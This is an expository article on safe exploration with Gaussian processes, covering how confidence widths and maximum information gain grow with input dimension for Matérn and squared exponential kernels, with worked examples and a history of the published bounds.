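# How maximum information gain and confidence widths grow with input dimension in safe exploration with Gaussian processes

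## Safe exploration with a Gaussian process

Safe exploration means learning about an unknown function by trying inputs one at a time, when some inputs do damage and nobody knows beforehand which ones. For example, an engineer tuning a flying robot's controller has to test each setting in flight, and a bad setting can cause a crash. A Gaussian process, a probability model over functions, helps by turning a few measurements into an estimate with an error bar at every input, including untried ones. The engineer then tries only settings whose whole error bar lies on the safe side. How much the engineer can learn this way depends heavily on the input dimension d, the number of coordinates in each input.

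Safe exploration problems arise in practice even when the input has few dimensions. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) uses data on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured rats. Each input is a placement of electrodes, described by four coordinates, and a bad placement is often painful.

### The setting

An input x is safe if the constraint function s satisfies s(x) ≥ 0, and unsafe otherwise. If the threshold is not zero, we can subtract it from the function first. In the robot case, s(x) might be the smallest distance to an obstacle during a flight with setting x. The engineer cannot compute s and can only measure it with slight error, as y = s(x) + noise.

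The engineer usually also wants to maximize an objective f, which measures performance. Sui and colleagues used one function for both performance and safety, so "safe" meant "performs above a minimum". *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) separates the two, because an aggressive robot controller may track its path well on average and still overshoot a physical limit. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) also separates them, with a single constraint, and is the simplest version to keep in mind.

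Every method in this family assumes a small starting set S_0 of inputs that are certain to be safe, because with no information even the first trial could be unsafe. For a robot, a simulation or past experience often supplies a setting that performs badly but does not crash. Exploration then works outward from S_0, so it may never reach the best safe input overall, for instance if a band of unsafe inputs separates that input from S_0.

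### The kernel and the posterior

A measurement at one input can reveal something about another only if the function's values at the two are related. The kernel k(x,x′) puts a number on that relation: it is the covariance between the values at x and x′, and when k(x,x) = 1, as it is from here on, it is simply their correlation. Let r be the distance between the two inputs. The squared exponential kernel is

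k(r) = exp(−r²/2l²),

where the lengthscale l sets the distance over which the correlation fades. The Matérn kernel has a second parameter ν for smoothness:

k(r) = (2^(1−ν)/Γ(ν)) · (√(2ν) r/l)^ν · K_ν(√(2ν) r/l),

with Γ the gamma function and K_ν a modified Bessel function. In practice people mostly use the cases in which this collapses to something short:

ν = 3/2: k(r) = (1 + √3 r/l) exp(−√3 r/l)

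ν = 5/2: k(r) = (1 + √5 r/l + 5r²/3l²) exp(−√5 r/l)

Larger ν means smoother functions. A Gaussian process with ν = 3/2 has one derivative (in the mean-square sense), and one with ν = 5/2 has two. As ν goes to infinity, the Matérn kernel becomes the squared exponential, whose functions have derivatives of every order. In *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) report Michael Stein's objection that such extreme smoothness is unrealistic for many physical processes. They add that kernels with ν ≥ 7/2 are hard to distinguish from the squared exponential using finite, noisy data. This is a problem for safe exploration because the two kernels lead to very different guarantees in high dimension, and the data may not be enough to tell which one fits.

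Now suppose the engineer has measured y_1, …, y_t at the inputs x_1, …, x_t, with noise of variance σ². Collect the measurements in a vector y_t, the correlations among the tried inputs in a t × t matrix K_t, and the correlations between a new input x and the tried ones in a vector k_t(x). If the model starts from a mean of zero everywhere, its estimate at x after t measurements (the posterior mean) and the square of its uncertainty there (the posterior variance) are

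μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ y_t

σ_t(x)² = k(x,x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ k_t(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance starts at k(x,x) and drops by an amount that depends on how strongly x correlates with the tried inputs. The variance formula includes the tried inputs but not the measured values y_t, so one can study how fast the posterior standard deviation σ_t(x) shrinks without knowing the function.

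### The norm bound B

Smoothness alone does not make a function safe to extrapolate, because a function with derivatives of every order can still fall below the threshold between two measurements. Safe extrapolation also requires a limit on how much the function can vary. In this literature, that limit is a bound B on the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions associated with the kernel.

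Each kernel has exactly one such space. Its members are weighted sums of kernel functions, f(x) = Σ a_i k(x,x_i), together with the limits of such sums (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*). For a finite sum, the squared norm is Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(x_i,x_j). For kernels that depend only on x − x′, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, interpret the norm as a kind of energy, which is high for functions that oscillate rapidly.

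With the squared exponential kernel, the function of least norm that equals +1 at one input and −1 at another has norm √(2/(1−c)), where c is the correlation between the two inputs. The norm is 1.42 when the inputs are three lengthscales apart and 4.13 when they are half a lengthscale apart. Assuming B = 2 therefore allows the first function and rules out the second. The bound also means that |f(x)| can never exceed B when k(x,x) = 1.

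Assuming the norm bound B is different from assuming that the function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. For the kernels used here, the two assumptions are incompatible, because random draws are rougher than RKHS functions and almost surely have infinite norm, as Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) note in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. Under the norm bound, the constraint is one fixed function, which an adversary could have picked, and randomness comes only from the measurement noise. The Gaussian process is then just a way to compute μ_t and σ_t. Most guarantees in this field assume the norm bound, which suits safety because there is only one robot, with one fixed constraint function.

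### From an interval to a safe set

Why should σ_t(x), a quantity from a probability model, bound the error for a fixed function? Kanagawa and colleagues give the answer for measurements without noise. In that case σ_t(x) equals the largest error that the estimate μ_t(x) can make at x over all functions of norm one. For a function of norm at most B the error is at most B times as large, so s(x) lies within Bσ_t(x) of the estimate with certainty. Noise adds a further term to the multiplier and turns certainty into high probability. The result is the confidence interval

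[μ_t(x) − β_tσ_t(x), μ_t(x) + β_tσ_t(x)],

with confidence multiplier β_t and confidence width 2β_tσ_t(x). (Srinivas and colleagues and Sui and colleagues write the same multiplier as β_t^(1/2), so their β_t is its square.)

Setting β = 2 gives roughly 95% coverage for a single Gaussian quantity, but this is not enough to guarantee safety, for two reasons that Fiedler and colleagues explain. The intervals have to hold at every input and in every round simultaneously, because one wrong interval can lead the algorithm to try an unsafe input. The 95% figure is also an average over random functions, while the engineer has a single fixed one. Implementations have often used a constant such as 2, 3 or 4 anyway, so the proof of safety does not apply to them.

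The lower end of the interval is the most pessimistic value still compatible with the data, and safety depends on that end alone. Bottero and colleagues define the safe set after t measurements as

S_t = {x : μ_t(x) − β_tσ_t(x) ≥ 0} ∪ S_{t−1}.

Taking the union with S_{t−1} keeps every certified input certified. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a chosen failure probability, all the intervals are correct, and so every input in every S_t is safe. Sui and colleagues build their safe set slightly differently, using an extra assumption about the function's slope, but they note that the intervals alone are enough to certify inputs.

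Everything depends on that "if". *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) lists what the condition depends on in practice: the choice of kernel and its parameters, the norm bound, and the assumptions about noise. The method has changed little in ten years. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still starts from a nonempty set of safe samples and uses intervals of the same form. Its focus is covering more kinds of noise.

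### One round in one dimension

This example has a one-dimensional input, a squared exponential kernel with l = 1, and noise with standard deviation 0.1, so σ² = 0.01. The starting set contains only x = 0. We hold the multiplier at β = 2 to keep the arithmetic short, so the caveat just given applies.

The engineer measures at x = 0 and reads 1.5. The correlation between x = 1 and x = 0 is exp(−½) = 0.607, so the posterior mean at x = 1 is 0.607 × 1.5/1.01 = 0.90 and the posterior standard deviation is √(1 − 0.607²/1.01) = 0.80. The lower end of the interval is 0.90 − 2 × 0.80 ≈ −0.69, which is below zero, so x = 1 can't be classed as safe even though its posterior mean is positive. By the same calculation, the lower end is above zero wherever the correlation with x = 0 is at least 0.805, so with this kernel the safe set runs from −0.66 to 0.66.

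A second reading at 0 would add little information, so suppose the engineer next measures at 0.6, close to the edge, and reads 1.3.

| Input x | Mean, one measurement | Standard deviation | Lower end | Mean, two measurements | Standard deviation | Lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.24 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 1.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.69 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.95 | −1.41 | 0.56 | 0.63 | −0.71 |

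The estimate at x = 1 has risen only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.98. The input is certified as safe because the standard deviation there has fallen from 0.80 to 0.28. The safe set now runs from about −0.76 to 1.18, so the engineer can measure near 1.1 next.

A low reading would have stopped the safe set from expanding on that side. If the instrument had shown 0.3 at x = 0.6, the standard deviation at x = 1 would still have dropped to 0.28, but the mean there would have fallen to −0.34 and x = 1 would have stayed outside the safe set.

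The size of the certified region depends on the kernel as well as the data. With the squared exponential kernel, the first reading of 1.5 certifies every input within 0.66 of the starting point. With a Matérn kernel of the same lengthscale, that distance falls to 0.54 for ν = 5/2, 0.47 for ν = 3/2 and 0.22 for ν = 1/2. A smaller ν allows rougher functions, which can drop faster away from a measured point, so each measurement certifies a smaller region.

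### Where the dimension comes in

The confidence width is a product, 2β_tσ_t(x), and the number of inputs works against the engineer through both factors.

The posterior standard deviation falls slowly. It becomes small at x only once there are measurements close by on all sides, and there are more sides in higher dimension. For example, suppose we again use the squared exponential kernel and take noise-free measurements at every corner of a cube whose edges are one lengthscale long. In one dimension, the cube is a line segment with two ends, and the standard deviation at the centre is 0.17. It rises to 0.34 in four dimensions, with 16 measurements, and to 0.47 in eight dimensions, with 256. The uncertainty grows despite the extra measurements because the centre is farther from the corners in higher dimension.

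The multiplier β_t grows with the input dimension, because a valid β_t has to guard against noise that resembles a real feature of the function, and a function that can vary in more directions has more possible features. In the one-dimensional example, raising β from 2 to 3 shrinks the distance certified safe on either side of the first measurement from 0.66 to 0.46, and raising it to 4 shrinks it to 0.35. Only more measurements can reduce a large σ_t(x), but the valid β_t also rises with the number of measurements.

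Srinivas and colleagues handled both factors in their analysis of GP-UCB, an optimization method that always tries the input with the highest upper confidence bound. They bounded its regret, the total shortfall of the chosen inputs' values below the best attainable value, in terms of the maximum information gain, which measures how much T measurements can reveal about an unknown function. Sui and colleagues extended this analysis to safety with their algorithm SafeOpt.

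## What maximum information gain measures

Information gain measures how far a set of noisy measurements narrows down an unknown function. Its definition rests on entropy, information theory's measure of how unpredictable a random quantity is. Suppose for now that the function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. Let the vector f hold its values at T chosen inputs, and let y hold the T measurements. The mutual information between the two is

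H(y) − H(y | f).

The first term is the entropy of the readings when the function is unknown. The second is the entropy that remains when the function is known exactly, and it comes only from the noise. The difference is the part of the readings' entropy that comes from not knowing the function. Mutual information is symmetric, so the difference is also the amount by which seeing y reduces the entropy of f.

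Srinivas and colleagues get a formula from the fact that everything here is Gaussian. A Gaussian vector with covariance Σ has entropy ½ log det(2πeΣ). The readings have covariance K + σ²I, where K comes from the function and σ²I from the noise. Once f is known, only σ²I remains. Subtracting the two entropies cancels the factors 2πe and leaves

½ log det(K + σ²I) − ½ log det(σ²I) = ½ log det(I + K/σ²).

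The maximum information gain γ_T is the largest value of this expression over all choices of T inputs. An input may be repeated, each time with fresh noise. Logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat (one bit is 0.69 nats).

The formula depends only on the kernel, the noise variance, the set of allowed inputs and T, not on the readings or the true function. Under the norm bound B, the function is fixed rather than random, so strictly speaking its mutual information with the measurements is zero. The log-determinant is still well defined, and the proofs use it to measure how complicated a function the kernel allows.

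### Two measurements

For two inputs with correlation c and noise variance 0.1, the matrix I + K/σ² has 11 on the diagonal and 10c off it, so its determinant is 121 − 100c². The information gain is ½ log 121 ≈ 2.40 if the inputs are uncorrelated and ½ log 40 ≈ 1.84 if their correlation is 0.9. If the engineer measures the same input twice, c = 1 and the gain is ½ log 21 ≈ 1.52.

The first measurement contributes 1.20 nats. The second adds another 1.20 nats if it is taken at an unrelated input, 0.65 at a strongly correlated input, and 0.32 at the same input as the first, where it only helps to average out the noise.

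A large γ_T means that the function is hard to learn. If the hundredth measurement can still reveal as much as the first, then the previous 99 gave almost no information about the function's value at that input. When γ_T is small, a few measurements are enough to learn most of the function. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore treat γ_T as a measure of how difficult it is to learn an accurate model.

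### Counting eigenvalues above the noise

The determinant of a matrix is the product of its eigenvalues. If λ_1, …, λ_T are the eigenvalues of K, the information gain is therefore

½ Σ log(1 + λ_i/σ²).

Each eigenvector of K gives a weighted combination of the T function values, and its eigenvalue is the variance of that combination under the model. These combinations are independent, so T correlated measurements are equivalent to T independent ones, the i-th with signal variance λ_i and noise variance σ². With two inputs at correlation 0.9, the eigenvectors correspond to the sum and the difference of the two values. The sum has eigenvalue 1.9, far above the noise variance. The model expects the two values to be nearly equal, so the difference has an eigenvalue of only 0.1, the same as the noise variance.

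The effective dimension counts how many of these combinations stand out from the noise:

tr(K(K + σ²I)⁻¹) = Σ λ_i/(λ_i + σ²).

An eigenvalue far above σ² adds nearly 1 to the sum, one far below it adds nearly 0, and one equal to σ² adds ½. *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov, 2026) calls the sum a "soft count" of the eigenvalues at or above the noise scale.

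| Correlation | Eigenvalues | Effective dimension | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 1.82 | 2.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 and 0.1 | 1.45 | 1.84 |
| 1 (same input) | 2 and 0 | 0.95 | 1.52 |

The effective dimension differs from the input dimension d. A function of one variable that oscillates many times across its range can have an effective dimension in the dozens, given enough measurements.

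The two measures differ in how they treat very large eigenvalues. If the engineer measures one input 1,000 times, K has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 1,000. The effective dimension stays just below 1, while the information gain reaches 4.6 nats, because each repetition still pins down the one value a little better. Janz and colleagues connect the two with an exact identity. For a single eigenvalue λ,

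∫ from σ² to ∞ of λ/(λ + t) · dt/t = ∫ from σ² to ∞ of (1/t − 1/(λ + t)) dt = log(1 + λ/σ²).

Summing over the eigenvalues and halving gives

½ log det(I + K/σ²) = ½ ∫ from σ² to ∞ of tr(K(K + tI)⁻¹) dt/t.

(Janz and colleagues leave the factor ½ out of their definition of information gain, so their values are twice as large.) The information gain thus adds up the effective dimension over every noise level from the actual one upward, with equal weight on each doubling of the noise. The effective dimension is often easier to bound, and integrating a bound that holds at all noise levels gives a bound on γ_T. Janz and colleagues obtain their growth rates this way.

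Read in the other direction, the identity makes the effective dimension a derivative. Flynn (2025), in *Relative Information Gain and Gaussian Process Regression*, shows that it measures how sensitive the information gain is to the noise: a small percentage cut in the noise variance raises the gain by half the effective dimension times that percentage. In the example with correlation 0.9, lowering the noise variance from 0.1 to 0.09 should add about ½ × 1.45 × log(0.1/0.09) = 0.076 nats. The exact increase is 0.077. Flynn also quotes an inequality that keeps the two measures close together:

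effective dimension ≤ 2 × information gain ≤ (1 + log(1 + λ_max/σ²)) × effective dimension,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Since λ_max is at most T when k(x,x) = 1, the two can differ by no more than a factor that is logarithmic in T.

### Computing the maximum

Evaluating the formula for a given set of inputs takes one determinant, but finding the best set is much harder. With four coordinates and ten possible settings for each, there are 10,000 inputs and about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 of them, and the value of each input depends on which others are in the set. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. A closely related problem is to choose rows and the matching columns of a large matrix to maximize the determinant. Hu, Sremac and colleagues (2025) study it in *Finding Maximum Determinant Principal Submatrices via Hadamard Bounds and Projection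 Methods* and note that even approximating the best value is hard.

The logarithm is easier to approximate. Srinivas and colleagues use a greedy rule that repeatedly picks the input that adds the most information. A measurement at x adds ½ log(1 + σ_{t−1}(x)²/σ²), so the greedy choice is the input with the largest posterior standard deviation σ_{t−1}(x). The rule works well because information gain is submodular, meaning that a measurement adds no more information to a set of measurements than it would to any subset of that set.

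To prove the guarantee, suppose the greedy rule has gained G nats so far, and let γ_T be the gain from the best possible set of T inputs. Adding that whole set to the greedy one would bring the total to at least γ_T. By diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of the T inputs alone must sum to at least γ_T − G, so at least one of them would add (γ_T − G)/T or more. The greedy rule picks the input that adds the most, so each step closes at least a fraction 1/T of the remaining gap to γ_T. After T steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/T)^T γ_T, which is less than γ_T/e, so the greedy set gains at least 1 − 1/e of the maximum, or about 63%.

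The greedy guarantee bounds the logarithm of the determinant to within a constant factor. That factor becomes an exponent on the determinant itself, which is a much weaker guarantee, so it does not contradict the hardness result for determinants.

On the interval from 0 to 1, with a squared exponential kernel of lengthscale 1, noise variance 0.1 and T = 2, the best pair of inputs is the two ends, which gives 2.22 nats. Every input is equally uncertain at the start, so the greedy rule might choose the midpoint first. It would then choose one of the ends, for a total of 1.88 nats, or 85% of the maximum.

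The greedy rule needs no readings, so the engineer can run it without flying the robot. Dividing the result by 0.63 gives an upper bound on γ_T. In this small case the bound is 2.98, which is loose, since two measurements with this noise can never yield more than 2.40.

### The ceiling

That limit of 2.40 is one case of a general ceiling. Hadamard's inequality states that the determinant of a positive definite matrix is at most the product of its diagonal entries. If k(x,x) ≤ 1, each diagonal entry of I + K/σ² is at most 1 + 1/σ². It follows that

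γ_T ≤ (T/2) log(1 + 1/σ²).

With k(x,x) = 1, a set of inputs reaches the ceiling exactly when the function values at those inputs are uncorrelated, which makes K the identity matrix. Measuring one input T times gives a floor of ½ log(1 + T/σ²). For 100 measurements with noise variance 0.1, γ_T therefore lies between 3.5 and 120 nats for any such kernel and any number of coordinates.

Input dimension moves γ_T between these limits. If the lengthscale stays fixed, adding a coordinate can never lower γ_T, because the larger cube contains the smaller one as a slice. For two measurements the whole curve is easy to write down. The best pair in the unit cube is two opposite corners, a distance √d apart. With lengthscale 1 and noise variance 0.1,

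γ_2 = ½ log(121 − 100e^(−d)).

This is 2.22 for one coordinate, 2.34 for two, 2.39 for four and 2.40 for eight, and it barely increases beyond that.

With more measurements, the same thing happens at a higher dimension. The typical (root-mean-square) distance between two random points in the unit cube is √(d/6). For a squared exponential kernel with lengthscale 0.5, the correlation at that distance is e^(−d/3), which is 0.72 for one coordinate and 0.0003 for 24. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) computes the information gain for this kernel and lengthscale. With 18 coordinates, the curve visibly separates from the ceiling only after about 3,000 measurements, and with 24 it has not done so by 5,000. The paper uses evenly spread inputs instead of searching for the best ones, so its values are at most γ_T, and γ_T must also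 reach the ceiling wherever the curve does.

Information gain depends on the distance between inputs relative to the lengthscale, and adding coordinates is only one way to increase that ratio. Hvarfner and colleagues also show a one-dimensional model with a lengthscale so short that its information gain follows the ceiling for about 20 measurements. *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (Tang and Paulson, 2026) instead reduces the distances by restricting the inputs to smaller and smaller cubes, using a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and lengthscale 0.5. With side lengths of 0.8 and 0.4, the information gain nearly matched the ceiling from 40 coordinates up, but with side lengths of 0.2 and 0.1 it fell below.

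For a fixed number of measurements, γ_T therefore cannot grow without limit as d increases. Formulas that grow without limit in d, such as the (log T)^(d+1) rate that Srinivas and colleagues give for the squared exponential kernel, describe growth in T with d held fixed. For T = 100 and d = 10, that expression is about 20 million, while the ceiling is 120. A γ_T near its ceiling is still a problem for the engineer, because each measurement then gives the model little information about inputs other than the one where it was taken.

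### Information gained at the inputs visited

Maximum information gain describes the most informative experiment possible, which is usually not the one the engineer runs. The realized information gain is the same log-determinant evaluated at the inputs the engineer actually measures, and it can be far smaller. Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, ran GP-UCB for 200 rounds on a one-dimensional function. The algorithm soon concentrated its measurements around the function's highest point, and from about the 30th round on, its information gain grew roughly as slowly as if it had been measuring a single input repeatedly.

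Safe exploration can also fall short of the maximum because it may measure only inside the safe set. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with noise variance 0.01, the measurements at 0 and 0.6 gave a realized gain of 4.04 nats. Moving the second measurement to the edge of the safe set would have given 4.11 nats. Without the safety restriction, two measurements on a long interval could have given 4.62 nats.

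Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, define a version of the maximum for this situation. It allows measurements only in an accessible set, such as the safe set, and counts only information about chosen target inputs, which may lie outside it. This restricted maximum is never larger than the ordinary one for the accessible set. However, the greedy guarantee does not always carry over. Diminishing returns hold exactly for a Gaussian process when the targets include every input the engineer may measure. When the targets lie beyond the edge of the safe set, two measurements together can give more information about them than the sum of what each gives alone. Hübotter and colleagues therefore have to assume diminishing returns, either exactly or approximately.

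Guarantees still use γ_T because they have to hold before the first flight. Each input depends on earlier noisy readings, so nobody can list the inputs in advance, and the maximum covers every sequence the algorithm might produce. After the data are collected, the realized gain can be computed from a single determinant. Fiedler and colleagues recommend confidence bounds that use the realized gain, because bounds that use γ_T require an upper estimate of the maximum and are wider.

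## How information gain grows with dimension for the two standard kernels

Hold the number of coordinates d fixed and let the number of measurements T grow. For the Matérn kernel, the maximum information gain then grows like

T^(d/(2ν+d)),

and for the squared exponential kernel it grows like

(log T)^(d+1) / (log log T)^d.

Janz and colleagues proved in 2026 that both rates are exact up to a constant factor. The Matérn rate is a power of T whose exponent approaches 1 as d increases, so γ_T grows almost as fast as T when d is large. The squared exponential rate is only a power of log T, but the exponent is d + 1. The constant factors also depend on d. With the few hundred or few thousand measurements an engineer can make, these factors often matter more than the rates.

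### Splitting the kernel

The proof first bounds the effective dimension, the soft count of combinations of function values that stand out from the noise. It splits the kernel into two parts, K_M and R_M, where M is a whole number to choose later. The part K_M has rank about M^d, which means that it can vary in only about M^d independent ways however many inputs the engineer measures. The part R_M has no such limit, but its variance is at most ε_M² at every input. For any T inputs and any M, it follows that

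effective dimension ≤ rank of K_M + (T/σ²) ε_M².

The effective dimension is a sum of terms λ/(λ + σ²), each less than 1 and at most λ/σ². In the directions that K_M can reach, the proof bounds each term by 1, so their sum is at most the rank of K_M. In the other directions, only R_M contributes. Its total variance over T inputs is at most Tε_M², and dividing by σ² gives the second term of the bound.

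The bound multiplies the variance left in R_M by T/σ², so this term is large when M is small. Increasing M shrinks it but raises the rank M^d, which increases the other term in the bound. The best bound comes from the M that balances the two terms.

One way to split the kernel is to condition on noise-free values at every point of a grid with M steps along each edge of the unit cube. K_M is the part of the kernel that those values determine. R_M(x,x) is the posterior variance that remains at x, so ε_M is the largest posterior standard deviation in the cube. The earlier example with measurements at the corners of a cube is the case M = 1.

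The number ε_M is also the largest value that a function of norm one can reach if it is zero at every grid point. The growth of γ_T therefore depends on how large such a function can become between zeros that are 1/M apart, and this maximum is lower for smoother functions.

### The Matérn rate

Functions in the Matérn kernel's RKHS have ν + d/2 derivatives in a mean-square sense. Turning a bound on averages into a bound at every input uses up d/2 of them, leaving ν. A function that is zero at every grid point is therefore at most a constant times M^(−ν) in absolute value. For ν = 5/2, halving the grid spacing reduces this bound by a factor of 5.7.

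The quantity to minimize is therefore

M^d + (T/σ²) M^(−2ν).

The two terms are equal when M = (T/σ²)^(1/(2ν+d)). Each term is then (T/σ²)^(d/(2ν+d)), which bounds the effective dimension up to a constant.

The integral identity from the previous section converts it into a bound on information gain. Write p for d/(2ν+d). At noise level t the effective dimension is at most about (T/t)^p, and

½ ∫ from σ² to ∞ of (T/t)^p dt/t = (1/2p) (T/σ²)^p.

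The rate stays the same. As the noise level t rises, (T/t)^p falls quickly, so most of the integral comes from noise levels close to the actual one, and no logarithm appears.

### The squared exponential rate

For the squared exponential kernel, polynomials give a better split than a grid. The idea is easiest to see by multiplying out the square in the exponent:

k(x,x′) = exp(−|x|²/2l²) · exp(−|x′|²/2l²) · Σ_n (x·x′)^n / (l^(2n) n!).

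Let K contain the terms up to n = m. Each term is a sum of products of monomials of total degree n, such as x_1²x_3 for n = 3. The rank of K is therefore at most the number of monomials of degree m or less in d variables, which is the binomial coefficient C(m+d, d).

The remainder at an input x is exp(−|x|²/l²) Σ_(n>m) (|x|²/l²)^n / n!, which is the probability that a Poisson random variable with mean |x|²/l² exceeds m. On a unit cube centred at the origin, |x|² is at most d/4, so the mean is at most d/(4l²).

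The factorial in the denominator makes the remainder shrink very fast. With one coordinate and l = 1, keeping degrees up to 4 takes 5 monomials and leaves a variance below 0.00001. With ten coordinates, this takes 1,001 monomials and leaves a variance of up to 0.11.

Janz and colleagues use a more general version with Chebyshev polynomials, which stay between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1. They keep the M^d products whose degree is below M in each coordinate. The remainder then falls like ϱ^(−M), where ϱ measures how far the kernel extends into the complex plane. The squared exponential kernel extends to the whole plane, so ϱ can be arbitrarily large, but the kernel grows there like exp(cϱ²) for some constant c. Choosing ϱ = √M limits that growth to exp(cM) and gives an ε_M of about exp(−cM log M), with a different constant c.

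The quantity to minimize is now

M^d + (T/σ²) exp(−2cM log M).

The second term becomes negligible once M log M exceeds a constant times log(T/σ²), which happens when M is about log T / log log T. The effective dimension is then of order (log T / log log T)^d.

The information gain has one more factor of log T than the effective dimension. The effective dimension barely changes when the noise level doubles, so each doubling between σ² and T adds a similar amount to the integral, and the number of doublings is proportional to log T.

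### Why the rates cannot be lower

The information gain from any one set of T inputs is a lower bound on γ_T. If the set's kernel matrix K has m eigenvalues of at least θσ², this gain is at least (m/2) log(1 + θ). We can therefore get a large lower bound by finding inputs for which m is large.

For the Matérn kernel, Janz and colleagues place the inputs on a regular lattice with about T^(1/d) points along each edge of the cube, where the useful directions are waves. A kernel's spectral density describes how much of its variance lies at each frequency, and for the Matérn kernel it falls as frequency^−(2ν+d). On a lattice of T points, a wave's variance is about T times the spectral density at its frequency, so it exceeds the noise variance σ² for frequencies up to about (T/σ²)^(1/(2ν+d)) in each coordinate. This cutoff is the M from the upper bound, and about M^d waves fall below it, so the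 two bounds match.

Waves do not fit exactly into a cube because a cube has edges. Janz and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the Matérn kernel with a weaker kernel that is zero beyond a certain distance, for which the waves fit the lattice exactly.

For the squared exponential kernel they use eigenfunctions. Any continuous kernel on the cube has an expansion

k(x,x′) = Σ_j λ_j φ_j(x) φ_j(x′),

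in which the eigenvalues λ_j decrease and the square of each eigenfunction φ_j averages to 1 over the cube. For this kernel, −log λ_j grows like j^(1/d) log j. If the engineer drew T inputs at random, the j-th direction would have variance Tλ_j on average. A concentration inequality for random matrices shows that at least one draw keeps a variance of ½Tλ_N or more in all of the first N directions at once.

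If N is a small multiple of (log T / log log T)^d, λ_N stays above T^(−1/4). Each of the N directions then exceeds the noise by a factor of order T^(3/4) and contributes order log T to the information gain. Multiplying N by log T gives the stated rate.

The proofs of both lower bounds assume a noise variance of at least 1. Less noise can only raise γ_T, so the lower bounds' rates in T also hold when the variance is below 1.

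The same methods cover kernels between the Matérn and the squared exponential. If the spectral density falls like exp(−τ·frequency^a) with a between 0 and 1, then γ_T grows like (log T)^(d/a+1). Every a above 1 gives the squared exponential rate, (log T)^(d+1)/(log log T)^d.

### How the rates were corrected

Srinivas and colleagues gave the first bounds on the maximum information gain γ_T, which are of order (log T)^(d+1) for the squared exponential kernel and T^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))) log T for the Matérn kernel with ν > 1. They relaxed the greedy rule to let each measurement observe any weighted combination of function values instead of a single value. The best combinations are then the leading eigenvectors, and γ_T is small if a few eigenvalues account for most of the variance. The hard step was replacing the continuous set of inputs with a finite one whose eigenvalues behave the same way.

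That first bound was far too high for the Matérn kernel. In 2020, David Janz, David Burt and Javier González improved it by covering the input space with small cubes and fitting a separate Gaussian process in each. For ν = 5/2, the powers of T compare as follows.

| Coordinates d | First bound, d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1)) | 2020 bound, d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+2)) | Exact power, d/(2ν+d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
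| 5 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The exact power first appeared in Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*. They kept the first D terms of the eigenfunction expansion and bounded the rest. If the variance of the rest is at most δ at every input and k(x,x) ≤ 1, then

γ_T ≤ ½ D log(1 + T/(σ²D)) + ½ δT/σ².

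With the known decay of the eigenvalues, this gives T^(d/(2ν+d)) (log T)^(2ν/(2ν+d)) for the Matérn kernel and (log T)^(d+1) for the squared exponential.

The inequality holds, but the bound on δ depends on an assumption. The variance of the discarded terms at x is Σ_(j>D) λ_j φ_j(x)². Vakili and colleagues assume that a single constant bounds all the eigenfunctions everywhere, so the decay of the eigenvalues controls this sum. Without this assumption, an eigenfunction whose square averages to 1 could have tall, narrow peaks, and γ_T is a maximum over all choices of inputs, including inputs at those peaks. If the inputs were random, averages would be enough and the assumption would be unnecessary, but in safe exploration the algorithm chooses the inputs.

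Vakili and colleagues support the assumption by citing a paper that gives eigenfunctions on a hypercube in closed form. Janz and colleagues point out that those eigenfunctions belong to a different operator, the Laplace operator, on a larger domain. They know of no proof that the assumption holds for either standard kernel. A smooth kernel doesn't guarantee it, since other researchers have constructed smooth kernels whose eigenfunctions grow without bound. The assumption may still hold for the Matérn kernel, and the power of T turned out to be right.

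Iwazaki avoided the assumption in 2025 by working on a sphere. There the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, and the squares of all the harmonics of one degree add up to a constant. A peak in one of them therefore has to coincide with low values in others, and the sum in δ stays under control. Carrying the result over to ordinary bounded regions gave

T^(d/(2ν+d)) (log T)^((4ν+d)/(2ν+d))

for ν > ½. The logarithmic factor is larger than in the bound by Vakili and colleagues, but the proof has no gap. For ν = 5/2, d = 10 and T = 1,000, the factor is about 13. The proof by Janz and colleagues removes it.

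Progress on the squared exponential kernel took longer. Vakili and colleagues described its rate as tight up to logarithmic factors, but the whole rate consists of logarithmic factors. According to Janz and colleagues, the best lower bound implied by earlier work was (log T)^(d/2−1)/(log log T)², where the exponent of log T is less than half that in the upper bound. Iwazaki (2026), in *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel*, reduced the upper bound to (log T)^(d+1)/(log log T)^d on any bounded closed region by tracking the decay of the eigenvalues more precisely. Janz and colleagues then supplied a matching lower bound.

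### The size of the region

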